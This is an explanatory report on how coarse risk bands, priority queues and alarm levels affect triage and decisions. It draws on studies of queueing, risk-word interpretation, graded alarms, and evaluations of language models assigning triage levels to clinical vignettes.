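When the server is 95% busy, one cut-point achieves about five-sixths of the reduction that a full ranking does. A fixed cut-point would lose some of that benefit, because the best cut-point changes with the load. Chen and Dong's formula puts about 22% of jobs in the low-priority class when the server is 80% busy, but only about 6% when it is 95% busy.

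This result concerns service times and does not carry over directly to urgency. Doing short jobs first shortens the queue because more people leave it per hour. A hospital that followed Chen and Dong's rule literally would treat sprained wrists before heart attacks, because sprains take less time to treat. Seeing urgent patients first, when their reviews take as long as anyone else's, changes which patients wait longer but not the average wait.

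Two economic models are closer to triage because their customers differ in how much waiting costs them. Nazerzadeh and Randhawa (2018), in *Near-Optimality of Coarse Service Grades for Customer Differentiation in Queueing Systems*, found that two grades of service bring a firm close to its maximum revenue when the system is large and waiting costs are linear. Gurvich, Lariviere and Ozkan (2019), in *Coverage, Coarseness and Classification*, found that two priority levels suffice both for a firm maximising revenue and for a planner maximising social welfare, although the two would put different customers in the upper level. Patients do not buy their place in a triage queue, so these models give only indirect support, but they suggest that where a hospital puts its cut-points may matter more than whether it has three bands or five.

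### Naming a diagnosis before choosing a queue

Triage can also lose information before anyone assigns a priority. Many AI systems for chest X-rays identify a likely disease, then look up its urgency. *Feature-Driven Priority Queuing* (Singh, Gurvich and Van Mieghem) compared this approach with a model trained to assign each image directly to a queue.

Kellogg Insight's *How a Different AI Approach Can Cut the Queue* (2026) describes the test, which used 112,120 anonymised chest X-rays. The researchers consulted clinicians about the urgency of 13 lung conditions. Under both designs, the same image-classification system, MobileNet, sorted the images into four queues: critical, urgent, important and routine. The direct design reduced the total simulated cost of waiting by more than 30%. In the researchers' theoretical analysis, the two designs performed equally well only if the system always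 named the right disease.

Both designs sorted images into four queues, so the number of priority levels cannot explain the difference. The loss came from naming a single finding before choosing a queue. Suppose an image has a 40% chance of showing a collapsed lung, for which an hour's delay causes 100 units of harm, and a 60% chance of showing nothing serious, for which it causes 1. A system that must name one finding picks the most likely, "nothing serious", and sends the image to the routine queue. But the expected harm from an hour's delay is 40.6 units, about twice that for an image that certainly shows a condition for which the delay causes 20. A system that assigns the queue directly from the image can learn to put the first image ahead of the second.

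The saving comes from a simulation and depends on the waiting costs the researchers assigned. According to Lee, Namkoong and Zeng, whose own study is described below, the model also assumes linear waiting costs and fixed priorities, the conditions that most favour strict priority.

A better order also helps only if patients spend much of their wait in the queue being reordered. The LungIMPACT trial, reported in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, randomised AI prioritisation by day across 93,326 chest X-rays requested in primary care. The median time to a CT scan was 53 days both with and without prioritisation. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 days without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Waits this long suggest that most of the delay came after someone had read the X-ray, when reordering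 the reading list could not shorten it.

### Content-moderation queues

Sometimes a scheduler has only the label. In *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024, revised 2026), Lee, Namkoong and Zeng asked how to use such labels when some of them are wrong. Their example is an online platform where an AI model sorts comments into classes before human reviewers check them.

The simulation used real comments that mentioned one of five demographic groups. Splitting each group into toxic and non-toxic comments gave ten classes. The system was given the group each comment mentioned but had to predict whether the comment was toxic. Penalties were quadratic, with weights from 10 to 25 for toxic comments and 1 for non-toxic ones. Reviewers worked at close to full capacity.

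Lee and colleagues' rule gives each predicted label the average weight of the comments that receive it, using error rates measured on earlier data. A toxic comment has a weight of 25 and a non-toxic one has a weight of 1. If 10% of the comments about LGBTQ people that the model labels "non-toxic" are in fact toxic, the label's weight is 0.1 × 25 + 0.9 × 1 = 3.4. A naive scheduler, which treats every label as true, would use 1. The rule also corrects the expected review time and raises a label's priority the longer its oldest comment waits.

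The naive rule performed worse than a scheduler that knows every comment's true class, and the corrected rule reduced this gap by about 30%. Like replacing "medium" with the band's average risk, the correction makes better use of the label but cannot distinguish between comments that share it.

Accuracy was a poor guide to which classifier the platform should use. Among 500 versions of the model, those with accuracy between 80% and 85% differed by up to 15–20% in theoretical queueing cost, and some less accurate versions had lower costs than more accurate ones. Confusing two classes with similar costs hardly affects the queue, but misclassifying a high-cost comment as a low-cost one can delay it for a long time.

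### Efficiency and equity when a rule pools people

When places are limited, ties within a band also affect which groups of people get them. *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2019) proves a theorem about this for rules that admit the highest-ranked applicants first.

A function f maps each applicant's features to their true value for admission. Each applicant belongs to an advantaged group A or a disadvantaged group D. A simplified rule sorts applicants into cells, assigns everyone in a cell the cell's average value, and admits the cells with the highest averages first. The rule's efficiency is the average true value of the people admitted, and its equity is the share of places that go to group D.

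The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- Two applicants with the same features have the same value, whichever group they belong to.
- The ratio of A members to D members rises with every step up in value, so group D has fewer people with high values.
- No two different sets of applicants have the same average value by coincidence.
- At least one cell combines people with different values.
- Within each cell, the feature combinations included for one group are all included for the other too, unless the cell contains only one group.

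Under these conditions, some other rule is at least as efficient and equitable for every number of places, and strictly better on both for at least one number. The last condition excludes some complicated ways of pooling people, but ordinary triage bands meet it if the cut-points are the same for everyone.

Suppose a rehabilitation programme has limited places, and each patient has either an 80% or a 20% chance of benefiting. Group A has 60 patients with the higher chance and 40 with the lower. Group D has 30 and 70. A coarse rule puts all 200 in one band and picks patients at random.

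| Rule | 30 places: patients who benefit | 30 places: from group D | 90 places: patients who benefit | 90 places: from group D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One band | 14.1 | 15 | 42.3 | 45 |
| Rank by score | 24 | 10 | 72 | 30 |
| D's high scorers first, everyone else in one band | 24 | 30 | 48.7 | 54.7 |

The last rule is better than the single band on both measures, but it uses group membership, which the law may forbid. Ranking everyone by score, which most people would try first, is much more efficient but gives group D fewer places. The theorem shows that a better rule exists, but in this case adding detail is not enough to produce it.

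Kleinberg and Mullainathan's second result is that a coarse rule gives a manager who cares only about results a reason to favour one group. With the scores available, knowing a patient's group adds nothing to the prediction. In the single band, however, the average chance of benefiting is 56% for group A and 38% for group D. Giving group A all 30 places would raise the expected number who benefit from 14.1 to 16.8 and leave group D with no places.

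Triage often reverses the second assumption. A high score in triage means high risk, and a poorer group may have more high-risk patients, whereas a poorer group of job applicants would have fewer high scorers. The sicker group then corresponds to group A in the table, and it gets 20 of the 30 places when doctors rank by score, compared with 15 when they use one band. For such a group, coarse bands are worse on both counts, and ranking by score helps without anyone considering group membership.

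## How people read and act on risk labels

A nurse who reads "medium" on a screen has to decide what level of risk the word means, whereas a computer can sort the queue by score whatever the bands are called. The worked example assumes that she knows the band's average risk is 10%, but many people who read these labels have never seen such a figure. When psychologists ask people what number a risk word stands for, the answers cover almost the whole range from 0% to 100%.

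### The numbers people attach to risk words

Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, reviewed 33 studies of how members of the public respond to English risk words. In 24 of the studies, participants gave a number for each word. These are some of the results:

| Word | Average across studies | Lowest and highest study average | Lowest and highest individual answer |
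|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10% | 7–21% | 0–80% |
| Unlikely | 18% | 13–27% | 0–85% |
| Common | 59% | 34–71% | 10–100% |
| Probable | 70% | 66–74% | 20–100% |
| Very likely | 84% | 75–93% | 20–100% |

The individual answers come from only four studies, but they overlap so much that one person's "rare" can mean a higher probability than another person's "common". The severity of the event made little difference, with "rare" averaging 10% for severe events and 14% for mild ones.

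*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites several literature reviews which found that each person tends to use a word fairly consistently, although some studies found that the meaning changes with context. This consistency makes differences between people harder to notice. If one nurse always takes "likely" to mean at least 50% and a colleague always takes it to mean at least 75%, neither will see anything odd in her own use of the word, and they could work together for years without discovering that they disagree.

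Official definitions of risk terms do not help readers who have never seen them. In 1998, the European Commission gave fixed meanings to five terms for the frequency of drug side effects. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) pooled ten randomised trials in which people read a short drug leaflet giving these frequencies in either words or numbers. The last column below shows how much higher readers' estimates were when they saw words rather than numbers.

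| Term | Official meaning | Extra risk estimated from words |
|---|---|---|
| Very common | 10% or more | 32 points |
| Common | 1% to under 10% | 35 points |
| Uncommon | 0.1% to under 1% | 11 points |
| Rare | 0.01% to under 0.1% | 10 points |

Even among people who had just read a number, only 9% to 50% repeated it correctly in the trials that reported accuracy. But people who read words also said they would be less likely to take the medicine, so misjudging the risk could affect their treatment.

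People have the same difficulty when they choose the words. In a survey in *Risk communication in clinical trials*, patients picked a European term for each of several frequencies. For a side effect that affects 1 person in 200, 45% chose "common" and only 29% chose the official term, "uncommon". A reader who doesn't know the official list exists might understand a writer who goes by instinct better than one who follows the list.

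*How does the side‐effect information in patient information leaflets influence...* (Webster, Weinman and Rubin, 2017) reports a survey of 1,003 adults in England who were asked how likely they thought they were to get a side effect with each description. According to *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the shares who answered "likely" or "very likely" were 52% for "very common", 45% for "common", 8% for "uncommon", 6% for "rare" and 4% for "very rare". The official scale has five levels, each about ten times as frequent as the next, but these readers responded as if it had two, which is closer to the problem of triage bands.

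Nearly all of this evidence concerns laypeople reading about medicines, whereas triage staff have training and see what happens to their patients. But training may not be enough to make them interpret risk labels consistently. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, in *Verbal probabilities*, cite research on weather forecasters, who learn to associate particular numbers with particular phrases, but whose interpretations vary as much as other people's when the context changes.

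### Words and numbers together

The best evidence on how people read verbal risk labels comes from a study of reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The reports define "very likely" as a probability above 90%, "likely" as above 66%, "unlikely" as below 33% and "very unlikely" as below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por asked people to read sentences from the 2007 report and put numbers on these terms. Their answers differed markedly from the official meanings, even when they had the definitions in front of them. The obvious repair is to print the number beside the word.

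*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises the expanded survey that grew out of this work, with 25 samples, 17 languages and almost 11,000 valid responses. In every sample, people took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. One group saw the sentences as published and could consult the table of definitions. Another saw the range next to each term, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". The second group's answers matched the IPCC's meanings better, distinguished the terms more clearly and varied less between languages.

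Wintle and colleagues tested why the table helps so little. They randomly assigned 924 people to read statements from US intelligence reports with the official range in brackets, with a link to a table, with a box that appeared when the mouse passed over the word, or with no definition. They measured how much each reader's range overlapped with the official one. For example, "very unlikely" officially means 5–20%. If a reader answers 1–15%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, so the overlap is 53%.

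The average overlap was 66% when the definition appeared in brackets and 32% with no definition. The link and the pop-up box did not substantially improve it. In an earlier survey by Budescu's team, people opened the linked table only one time in eight, and when Wintle and colleagues piloted the pop-up box, only four of 12 people noticed it. If a hospital explains its triage bands in a policy document or behind an information icon, most readers will probably not see the explanation.

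Adding numbers to verbal risk labels therefore helps readers, but adding a label to a number can mislead them. Yang and colleagues describe a trial in which 339 people read about the side effects of paclitaxel, a cancer drug. Those who saw a European term beside the numerical range gave higher estimates for every side effect than those who saw the range alone, and four of the differences were statistically significant. Both findings make sense if a number moves readers' estimates towards the intended meaning and a badly chosen word moves them away. Readers who see both then end up in between.

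The choice of word and range matters even when both appear. Budescu's colleagues derived new ranges for four IPCC terms from Americans' everyday use of them, then checked these ranges against answers from Australian and British readers. About 40% of the answers were consistent with the new ranges, compared with 26% for the official ones. The same approach would be awkward for triage because the dangerous risks often have low probabilities. A band from 5% to 20% may deserve a prompt response, but calling it "unlikely" would invite staff to ignore it. If it is called "medium" instead, a reader who takes that word to mean about 50% will overestimate the band's average risk fivefold.

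Budescu also recommends letting authors give a narrower range than the standard one when the evidence justifies it, such as "likely (65%–75%)". A triage screen could similarly show "Medium (15–20%)", which keeps the shared word and its standard response but still distinguishes the patient at 18% in the worked example from the patient at 6%.

It is less clear how much better people's decisions would be. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 161 articles on ways to present a single health probability. It found moderate to strong evidence that risk words change how large a probability seems or how people feel about it. Only three techniques had evidence that strong for changing behaviour or intentions: writing a risk as "1 in X", adding anecdotes, and describing the risk as a gain or a loss. Most of the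 studies measured immediate reactions, so the weaker evidence on behaviour and intentions may reflect what researchers chose to measure. The review also found only weak evidence about which format patients prefer. However, Andreadis and colleagues looked at a narrower set of studies and found that most people in 10 of 12 samples wanted numbers, alone or with words.

### Labels that change decisions

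Readers learn from words such as "poor", "good" and "abnormal" how to feel about a number as well as roughly how large it is. *Bringing Meaning to Numbers* (Peters, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2008) reports four studies in which students, working-age adults and older people judged health plans or hospitals from numerical quality scores. Half the participants saw only the scores, and the rest also saw labels marking how good or bad each score was.

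*Bringing meaning to numbers* (2009) reports that people judging hospitals made more use of quality scores when lines and labels divided the scale into categories. The labels changed people's preferences even though the scores were the same. With labels, those who were less comfortable with numbers also relied less on their mood at the time, which had nothing to do with the hospitals. Peters and colleagues considered whether the labels worked by simplifying the task, but their tests fitted better with an emotional explanation, in which a score of 65 has little influence until the reader feels that it is good or bad.

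One argument for bands is that readers may have no sense of what an exact score means. The score contains at least as much information as its band, by Blackwell's theorem, but it may then contribute less to the decision.

Labels can also make people overreact to a risk. Zikmund-Fisher, Fagerlin and colleagues (2007) gave women the results of an imaginary prenatal screening test for chromosomal problems. Some saw only the numerical risk, and others saw the same number with a label such as "positive" or "negative". Women who read "positive" or "abnormal" thought the risk was higher, worried more and were more interested in amniocentesis, a follow-up test that carries a small risk of miscarriage. The labels "negative" and "normal" had the opposite effect.

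Whether these women made a mistake depends on what they took the label to mean. If they took "positive" to mean that a specialist thought the risk high enough to justify further testing, it was advice, and a woman without a view of her own could reasonably follow it. But the specialist's cut-point includes a judgment about how bad a miscarriage is compared with an undetected condition. A woman who weighs these differently would act at a different level of risk, so following the label pushes her towards a decision based on someone else's priorities. Participants in the study by Peters and colleagues had less reason to disagree with their labels, since nearly everyone wants a good hospital.

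A second reference point can make results just past a cut-point seem less urgent. In a later experiment on laboratory results, Zikmund-Fisher, Scherer and colleagues (2018) used a number line to show people values just outside the normal range. Fewer people saw these results as urgent when the line also marked the point at which many doctors would start to be concerned. The same kind of display would help the doctor whose patient has a lipase result of 301, one unit above the cut-point for pancreatitis.

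### "Low risk" in suicide prevention

A reassuring label such as "low risk" may do the most harm. For a long time, mental health services sorted patients into low, medium and high risk of suicide, and the category could influence whether someone received treatment or went home.

Large, Kaneson and colleagues (2016) pooled 37 studies that classified psychiatric patients by risk and then followed them for an average of about five years. High-risk patients died by suicide more often than the others, but about 95% of them did not die by suicide during that time. Nearly half of the patients who died by suicide had been in the lower-risk groups. Quinlivan, Cooper and colleagues (2017) compared several risk scales across 483 episodes of self-harm in England and found that questionnaires did no better than clinicians' judgment. The AUROC for repeated self-harm within six months ranged from 0.55 for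 the weakest scale to 0.74 for the clinician's overall rating.

The same pattern appears in a milder form in the worked example, where 15 of the 50 patients who deteriorate are in the low band. A large group at low risk can easily contain as many eventual cases as a small group at high risk. If the hospital reads "low" as "safe" and stops observing the 750 patients in that band, it also stops observing the 15 who will deteriorate.

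In its 2022 guideline on self-harm, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for England, told staff not to use low, medium and high risk categories to predict suicide or repeat self-harm, or to decide who receives treatment or goes home. It asked them to focus on what each person needs and how to keep that person safe. NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide* (2025) extends this approach across mental health services. It replaces risk categories with a conversation about the person's circumstances and a safety plan that the patient and clinician make together, partly because suicidal thoughts can change quickly.

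Action thresholds help to explain this advice. A safety plan takes some time and can do little harm. If a clinician is willing to make 200 unneeded plans in order to make one that is needed, the threshold is 1/201, or about 0.5%. In Large and colleagues' studies, roughly 1% of the lower-risk patients died by suicide, so the lower-risk and higher-risk groups are both above the threshold and should have a plan. The categories don't help with this decision, and they do harm if staff take "low" as a reason to do nothing.

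Showing the exact score would not solve the problem, because the scores themselves predict suicide poorly. In the worked example, by contrast, the scores are accurate, and the information is lost because the hospital shows only the group. The case against "low" does not apply to every use of the word, because a low band is much safer when it has a response of its own. A low NEWS2 total, for example, still requires observations at least every 12 hours, so staff have more chances to notice a patient whose risk the score underestimated.

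### Alarms that show how likely an event is

People learn what an alarm means from how often it is right. Most alarms have two states, silent and sounding, and designers often make them very sensitive so that they miss nothing, which causes many false alarms. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) studied how people cope with false alarms in four laboratory experiments with 256 participants, varying the share of alarms that were real from 10% to 90%.

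When alarms could not be checked and no more than half were real, most participants left a substantial number unanswered. Some people in such experiments answer alarms in proportion to how many are real, so if 80% are real, they answer about 80%. This is a poor strategy, because someone who answers a random 80% is wrong 32% of the time, while someone who answers all of them is wrong 20% of the time. When Manzey and colleagues let participants check each alarm against other data, far fewer alarms went unanswered, even if checking took more effort. Extra work on other tasks did affect how people responded.

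A **likelihood alarm** uses more than two states to show how probable an event is. For example, red might mean that the event is almost certainly happening and yellow that it might be. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk tested alarms with two, three and four levels, including green for "normal". Forty-four master's students acted as chemical plant operators, calculating and placing orders for chemicals while an automatic system inspected 100 containers, 30 of which were faulty. After each alert, they had five seconds to decide whether to repair the container, with no other information about it. They lost two points for each needless repair or missed fault, and they earned money for their score.

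Each student used one of the three systems. All three gave 68 alerts and were equally good at detecting faults, and they differed only in how finely they divided the alerts. After practising, the students learned how often each kind of alert was right. The number of faults at each level below is calculated from those rates and rounded to whole containers.

| System | Alert | Alerts | Real faults | Alerts answered, on average |
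|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | Red | 68 | 29 | 38 |
| Three levels | Red | 16 | 14 | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 15 | 12 |
| Four levels | Red | 16 | 14 | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 9 | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 6 | 1 |

Students with two levels answered just over half of the alerts, without any information about which ones to choose. Students with three or four levels answered fewer on average, though not significantly so, and chose much better which ones to answer. They made significantly fewer wrong decisions with three levels than with two, and fewer again with four. The improvement came from fewer needless repairs. The number of missed faults did not differ significantly between the systems.

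The two kinds of error count equally in this game, so players can be compared with an ideal player who answers only alerts that are more than 50% likely to be real. With the two-level alarm, the ideal player ignores every alert, because only 43% are real, and makes 29 errors. With three levels, the ideal player answers red alerts, ignores yellow ones, and makes 17 errors. A fourth level does not reduce the errors further, because amber alerts are real exactly half the time, so answering them produces as many errors as ignoring them.

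If the students chose at random between alerts of the same colour, their average responses imply about 35 errors with two levels, 22 with three and 18 with four. The fourth level apparently helped by improving how they responded to the alerts. With three levels, they answered 12 yellow alerts that they should have ignored, but with four, yellow alerts were so rarely correct that the students almost never answered them. The number of levels can therefore affect how well people use information, as well as how much they receive.

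The students ignored 33 of 34 yellow alerts, and the same behaviour might be disastrous in a hospital. In the four-level system, 18% of yellow alerts are real. The ward nurse in the earlier example has an action threshold of 4.8%, so at these alert rates the nurse should respond to every yellow alert.

### Whether users merge the extra levels

Wiczorek and colleagues were cautious about their result. Students with four alert levels answered all the red alerts and most of the amber ones, and treated yellow almost like green. The students may have simplified the system into a two-level alarm with its cut-point between yellow and amber. If so, the designers could have obtained the same benefit by moving the cut-point on a two-level alarm, without adding colours.

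Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019), in *Do we really need more stages?*, tested this explanation by comparing a four-level alarm, a three-level alarm, a two-level alarm that sounded readily and a two-level alarm that sounded only on stronger evidence. Participants again did another task at the same time. Compared with the alarm that sounded readily, only the four-level alarm and the stricter two-level alarm improved how well the person and the machine together told real events from false ones. The stricter two-level alarm also led to the fewest missed events of the four.

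That last result is surprising because a stricter alarm by itself misses more faults. A possible explanation comes from the figures in the earlier experiment. A two-level alarm with its cut-point between yellow and amber would sound 34 times and be right in 23 of them (68%). It would miss seven of the 30 faults, compared with one for the sensitive alarm. But users of the sensitive alarm ignored 30 of its 68 alerts. If they chose which ones to ignore at random, they would have missed about 13 more faults. People who trust the stricter alarm and answer nearly every alert could easily miss fewer faults overall.

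Some evidence also suggests a limit to how many levels people can use. Balaud and Manzey (2015), in *The more the better?*, compared alarms with three, four and five levels in an experiment with 48 participants. People made a higher percentage of correct decisions with four or five levels than with three, but four and five did not differ significantly. Balaud and Manzey conclude that four levels is best. An experiment this size could have missed a small benefit from the fifth level, though the result fits the calculations for grouped measurements, where each extra group also adds less than the one before.

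### Graded warnings from a more reliable system

As an AI system becomes more accurate, intermediate warnings may become less useful. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) had 18 graduate students search X-ray images of baggage for knives, guns and other forbidden items. Thirty percent of the bags contained such items. Unlike the chemical plant operators, the students could examine the evidence themselves, for up to nine seconds per image.

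The computer's advice was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, with six students at each level. Every student tried a two-level version, which showed "Danger" or "Safe", and a four-level version, which added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain cases. Zhou measured performance by d′, which is zero for someone who cannot tell dangerous bags from safe ones and rises as they improve.

At 90% reliability, the students did significantly better with two levels (d′ of about 2.8) than with four (1.87). The computer alone would have scored 2.56, so the students using four levels would have done better, on average, to accept its judgment every time. At 70% and 80% reliability, the difference between two and four levels was not significant.

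This may be because users of the more reliable system seldom saw the two uncertain messages. At 90% reliability, only 16 of every 100 images received one, compared with 64 at 70%. Users still had to learn and remember both messages, which Zhou suggests added confusion and opportunities for error while conveying little of value.

With six people in each group, one or two unusual students could have produced the result at 90%. The data also don't support Zhou's recommendation of graded alarms for less reliable systems, where they had no significant advantage. Students in the 70% group said in interviews that they wanted more information from a system they could not trust, but that isn't evidence that they would perform better with it.

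### Likelihood ratios for clinicians

A hospital could change what the reported number means instead of how many risk levels there are. If an AI system reports a 30% chance of a blood clot in the lung and the doctor had already estimated 10%, the doctor has no simple way to combine the two. The 30% includes the system's own starting assumptions, and the doctor may have information about the patient that the system doesn't.

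A likelihood ratio avoids part of this difficulty because it measures only how far the system's finding should move an existing estimate. A continuous likelihood ratio gives each score its own factor, so a result just above a cut-point is not weighted the same as an extreme one. As with the blood result in the earlier example, the finding still has to be evidence that the existing estimate doesn't already include.

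A registered trial at the University of California, San Francisco, will test whether this helps. UCSF's *Transforming Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes a plan for 100 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to read eight invented cases of chest pain or breathlessness. For each case, they will estimate the probability of five diagnoses, see the output of a simulated AI system and then revise their estimates. The output will be either a plain probability or one that updates the clinician's own estimate, with or without a 95% confidence interval. Half of the predictions will be deliberately misleading, to test whether updating the clinician's estimate or showing the interval helps clinicians recover from bad advice.

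The trial has not begun recruiting, and its main outcome is diagnostic accuracy. A positive result would show that clinicians can make good use of more detail than a band provides, at least when they are working from a written case with no patients waiting. None of the four displays is a band, so the trial will not test the comparison that matters most for triage.

### When fewer levels serve the reader better

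The alarm experiments support using fewer levels when the reader has one action to take and no time to check. The reader then needs only a well-placed cut-point, and an intermediate level mostly makes it easier to hesitate or to ignore a real event. Zirk and colleagues' stricter alarm is the clearest example. A very reliable system may be another, if Zhou's result holds up in a larger study.

Triage differs from these laboratory tasks in that serious events are much rarer. In the chemical plant, 30% of containers were faulty, but in the worked example only 5% of patients deteriorate. Suppose the four-level alarm kept the same ability to tell events from non-events and moved to the ward. The share of alerts that are real would change as follows:

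| Alert | When 30% of cases are events | When 5% of cases are events |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 88% | 46% |
| Amber | 50% | 11% |
| Yellow | 18% | 3% |
| Green | 3% | 0.4% |

A red alert that was nearly always right in the laboratory would now be wrong more than half the time. Staff who judge it by how often it is right may begin to ignore it, although a 46% risk of deterioration is far above any threshold in the earlier examples. Training would have to explain that an alert can be worth acting on even if it is usually false.

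At these rates, the ward nurse, whose threshold is 4.8%, should respond to red and amber and can leave yellow to routine observation. A two-level alarm that triggers at amber or above would serve her as well as four levels. The critical care team, whose threshold is 15%, should respond only to red. If both use the same screen, they need three levels. A hospital that merged red and amber to simplify the nurse's task would remove the distinction the team needs.

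An intermediate level is also useful when the reader can check before acting, as in the earlier blood test example. Manzey and colleagues' participants ignored far fewer alarms once they could check them. This suggests that "medium" works best with an instruction to find out more and the time to do it. Without either, a busy nurse has to treat the patient as high or low, much as the students did with amber and yellow. A message that the AI has deferred a case to staff is another label they have to interpret and act on.

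A hospital can find out whether its staff treat its risk levels differently by comparing their responses to each one. If staff respond to two adjacent levels in the same way, merging them would simplify the screen without changing anyone's care. But the hospital cannot tell from the response log alone whether the extra level is unnecessary or staff are neglecting patients who need attention. It also needs to know how many patients at each level later deteriorated and how much a visit could have helped them.

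## Language models made to pick one triage level

When a chatbot assigns a triage level directly from a patient's message, researchers can find its cutoffs between levels only by giving it cases and comparing its answers with doctors' answers. They usually tell it to pick one level from a short list, and this instruction can change the result.

### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service for health questions, in January 2026. Two days later, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing whether it would send people with emergencies to hospital. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), they wrote 30 clinical scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added measurements such as vital signs and laboratory results. They presented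 each of the 60 case descriptions in 16 ways, which produced 960 answers. The variations covered the patient's race and gender, obstacles to getting care, and whether family or friends had played down the symptoms.

The prompt asked for a short explanation, a confidence score from 0 to 100%, and one of four letters:

- A: stay at home and watch the symptoms
- B: arrange an appointment within a few weeks
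- C: get medical attention in the next 24 to 48 hours
- D: leave for the emergency department immediately

It also told ChatGPT Health to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first.

Three physicians set the correct answers using clinical guidelines. They accepted only one level for half of the vignettes and either of two adjacent levels for the other half.

| Accepted level | Vignettes | Answers | Correct | Too low | Too high |
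|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | | 64.8% |
| B | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | |
| A or B | 2 | 32 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| B or C | 4 | 64 | 75.0% | 1.6% | 23.4% |
| C or D | 24 | 384 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0% |

The headline that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies comes from the fourth row. When only one level was correct, the model did well in the middle of the scale and badly at both ends. Ramaswamy and colleagues call this central tendency bias, and suggest that very mild and very serious cases may be under-represented in the training data.

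The scoring also favours answers in the middle of the scale. C was acceptable for 38 of the 60 vignettes, so a chatbot that always answered C would be right on 63% of them while missing all four clear emergencies. ChatGPT Health was right on about 81%.

Of the 33 emergency answers that were too low, 28 came from one scenario, in which a patient's asthma attack had lasted 12 hours despite repeated use of an inhaler. The other five concerned diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin lets acids build up in the blood. All five came from the version with laboratory results. When ChatGPT Health had only the symptoms, it answered D all 16 times. In a separate test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, it answered D in all 128 attempts.

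The model's explanations sometimes contained a warning that the triage letter left out. In one asthma answer, it described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor ventilation, but cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring and chose C.

### Objections from reviewers and OpenAI

The journal published its reviewers' reports and Ramaswamy and colleagues' replies. One reviewer pointed out that the main result rested on four vignettes about two conditions. The reviewer also doubted that the study amounted to 960 separate tests, because varying details such as race and gender had little effect on most answers. The 52% figure is limited evidence about emergencies in general, since it comes from 64 answers about two scenarios. The researchers had added the 128 answers about classic emergencies in response to an earlier question about the small sample.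 The reviewer thought the combined results looked better for ChatGPT Health than the paper had first suggested.

Another reviewer objected that nobody had checked whether the vignettes resembled what real patients write. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that their vignettes were complete and well organised, so real messages would probably produce at least as many errors. They also accepted that a single-letter answer could not capture the hedged advice ChatGPT Health might give in an open conversation, but they kept the format because it is easy to score consistently.

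OpenAI made a similar objection. Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the service was built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people could use it while the company worked on its safety. Pulse Today's *ChatGPT failed to spot over 50% of medical emergencies, study finds* adds that OpenAI continually updates the model. These criticisms of the test are fair, but they are not evidence that ChatGPT Health does better in a conversation.

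### The same cases in four formats

In March 2026, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera tested how much the format matters and argued that the test's format, not the models' ability, caused the failures. A later version, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), adds a second experiment and withdraws the general claim that natural conversation restores performance.

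The first experiment tested five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 17 new scenarios. With exam-style instructions like Mount Sinai's, the models were right 63.6% of the time. They were right 70.1% of the time when the same cases were written as ordinary patient messages and the models could answer freely (6.4 points higher, calculated before rounding).

One asthma case showed a much larger effect. Three of the models chose the emergency letter in only 10 of 75 attempts, but recommended emergency care in all 75 of their prose answers. The two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

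This experiment changed more than the answer format. The natural messages also had different general instructions, and some left out measurements. Language models wrote the scenarios under a physician's direction.

The second experiment used the 60 original vignettes and six models. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had a language model rewrite each vignette as a patient might put it, without adding or removing facts. A physician checked the rewrites, and the researchers replaced eight of them. They then tested both the original and rewritten vignettes with two answer formats, a letter choice and free text. Two language models converted the free-text answers into letters.

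| Wording | Answer | Within the accepted levels | Emergencies rated below D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

This time, free-text answers to natural messages scored slightly lower than answers in the original test, 78.7% against 81.8%. Natural messages with a letter as the answer scored highest. Format therefore affects scores, but neither format is reliably better.

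The last column, which covers only the four emergency vignettes, shows under-triage rates of 17% to 50% for the same six models. None of these figures is directly comparable with the 52% for ChatGPT Health, because the six models were tested on only one of the 16 variations of each vignette. In that variation, ChatGPT Health rated one of the four emergencies too low.

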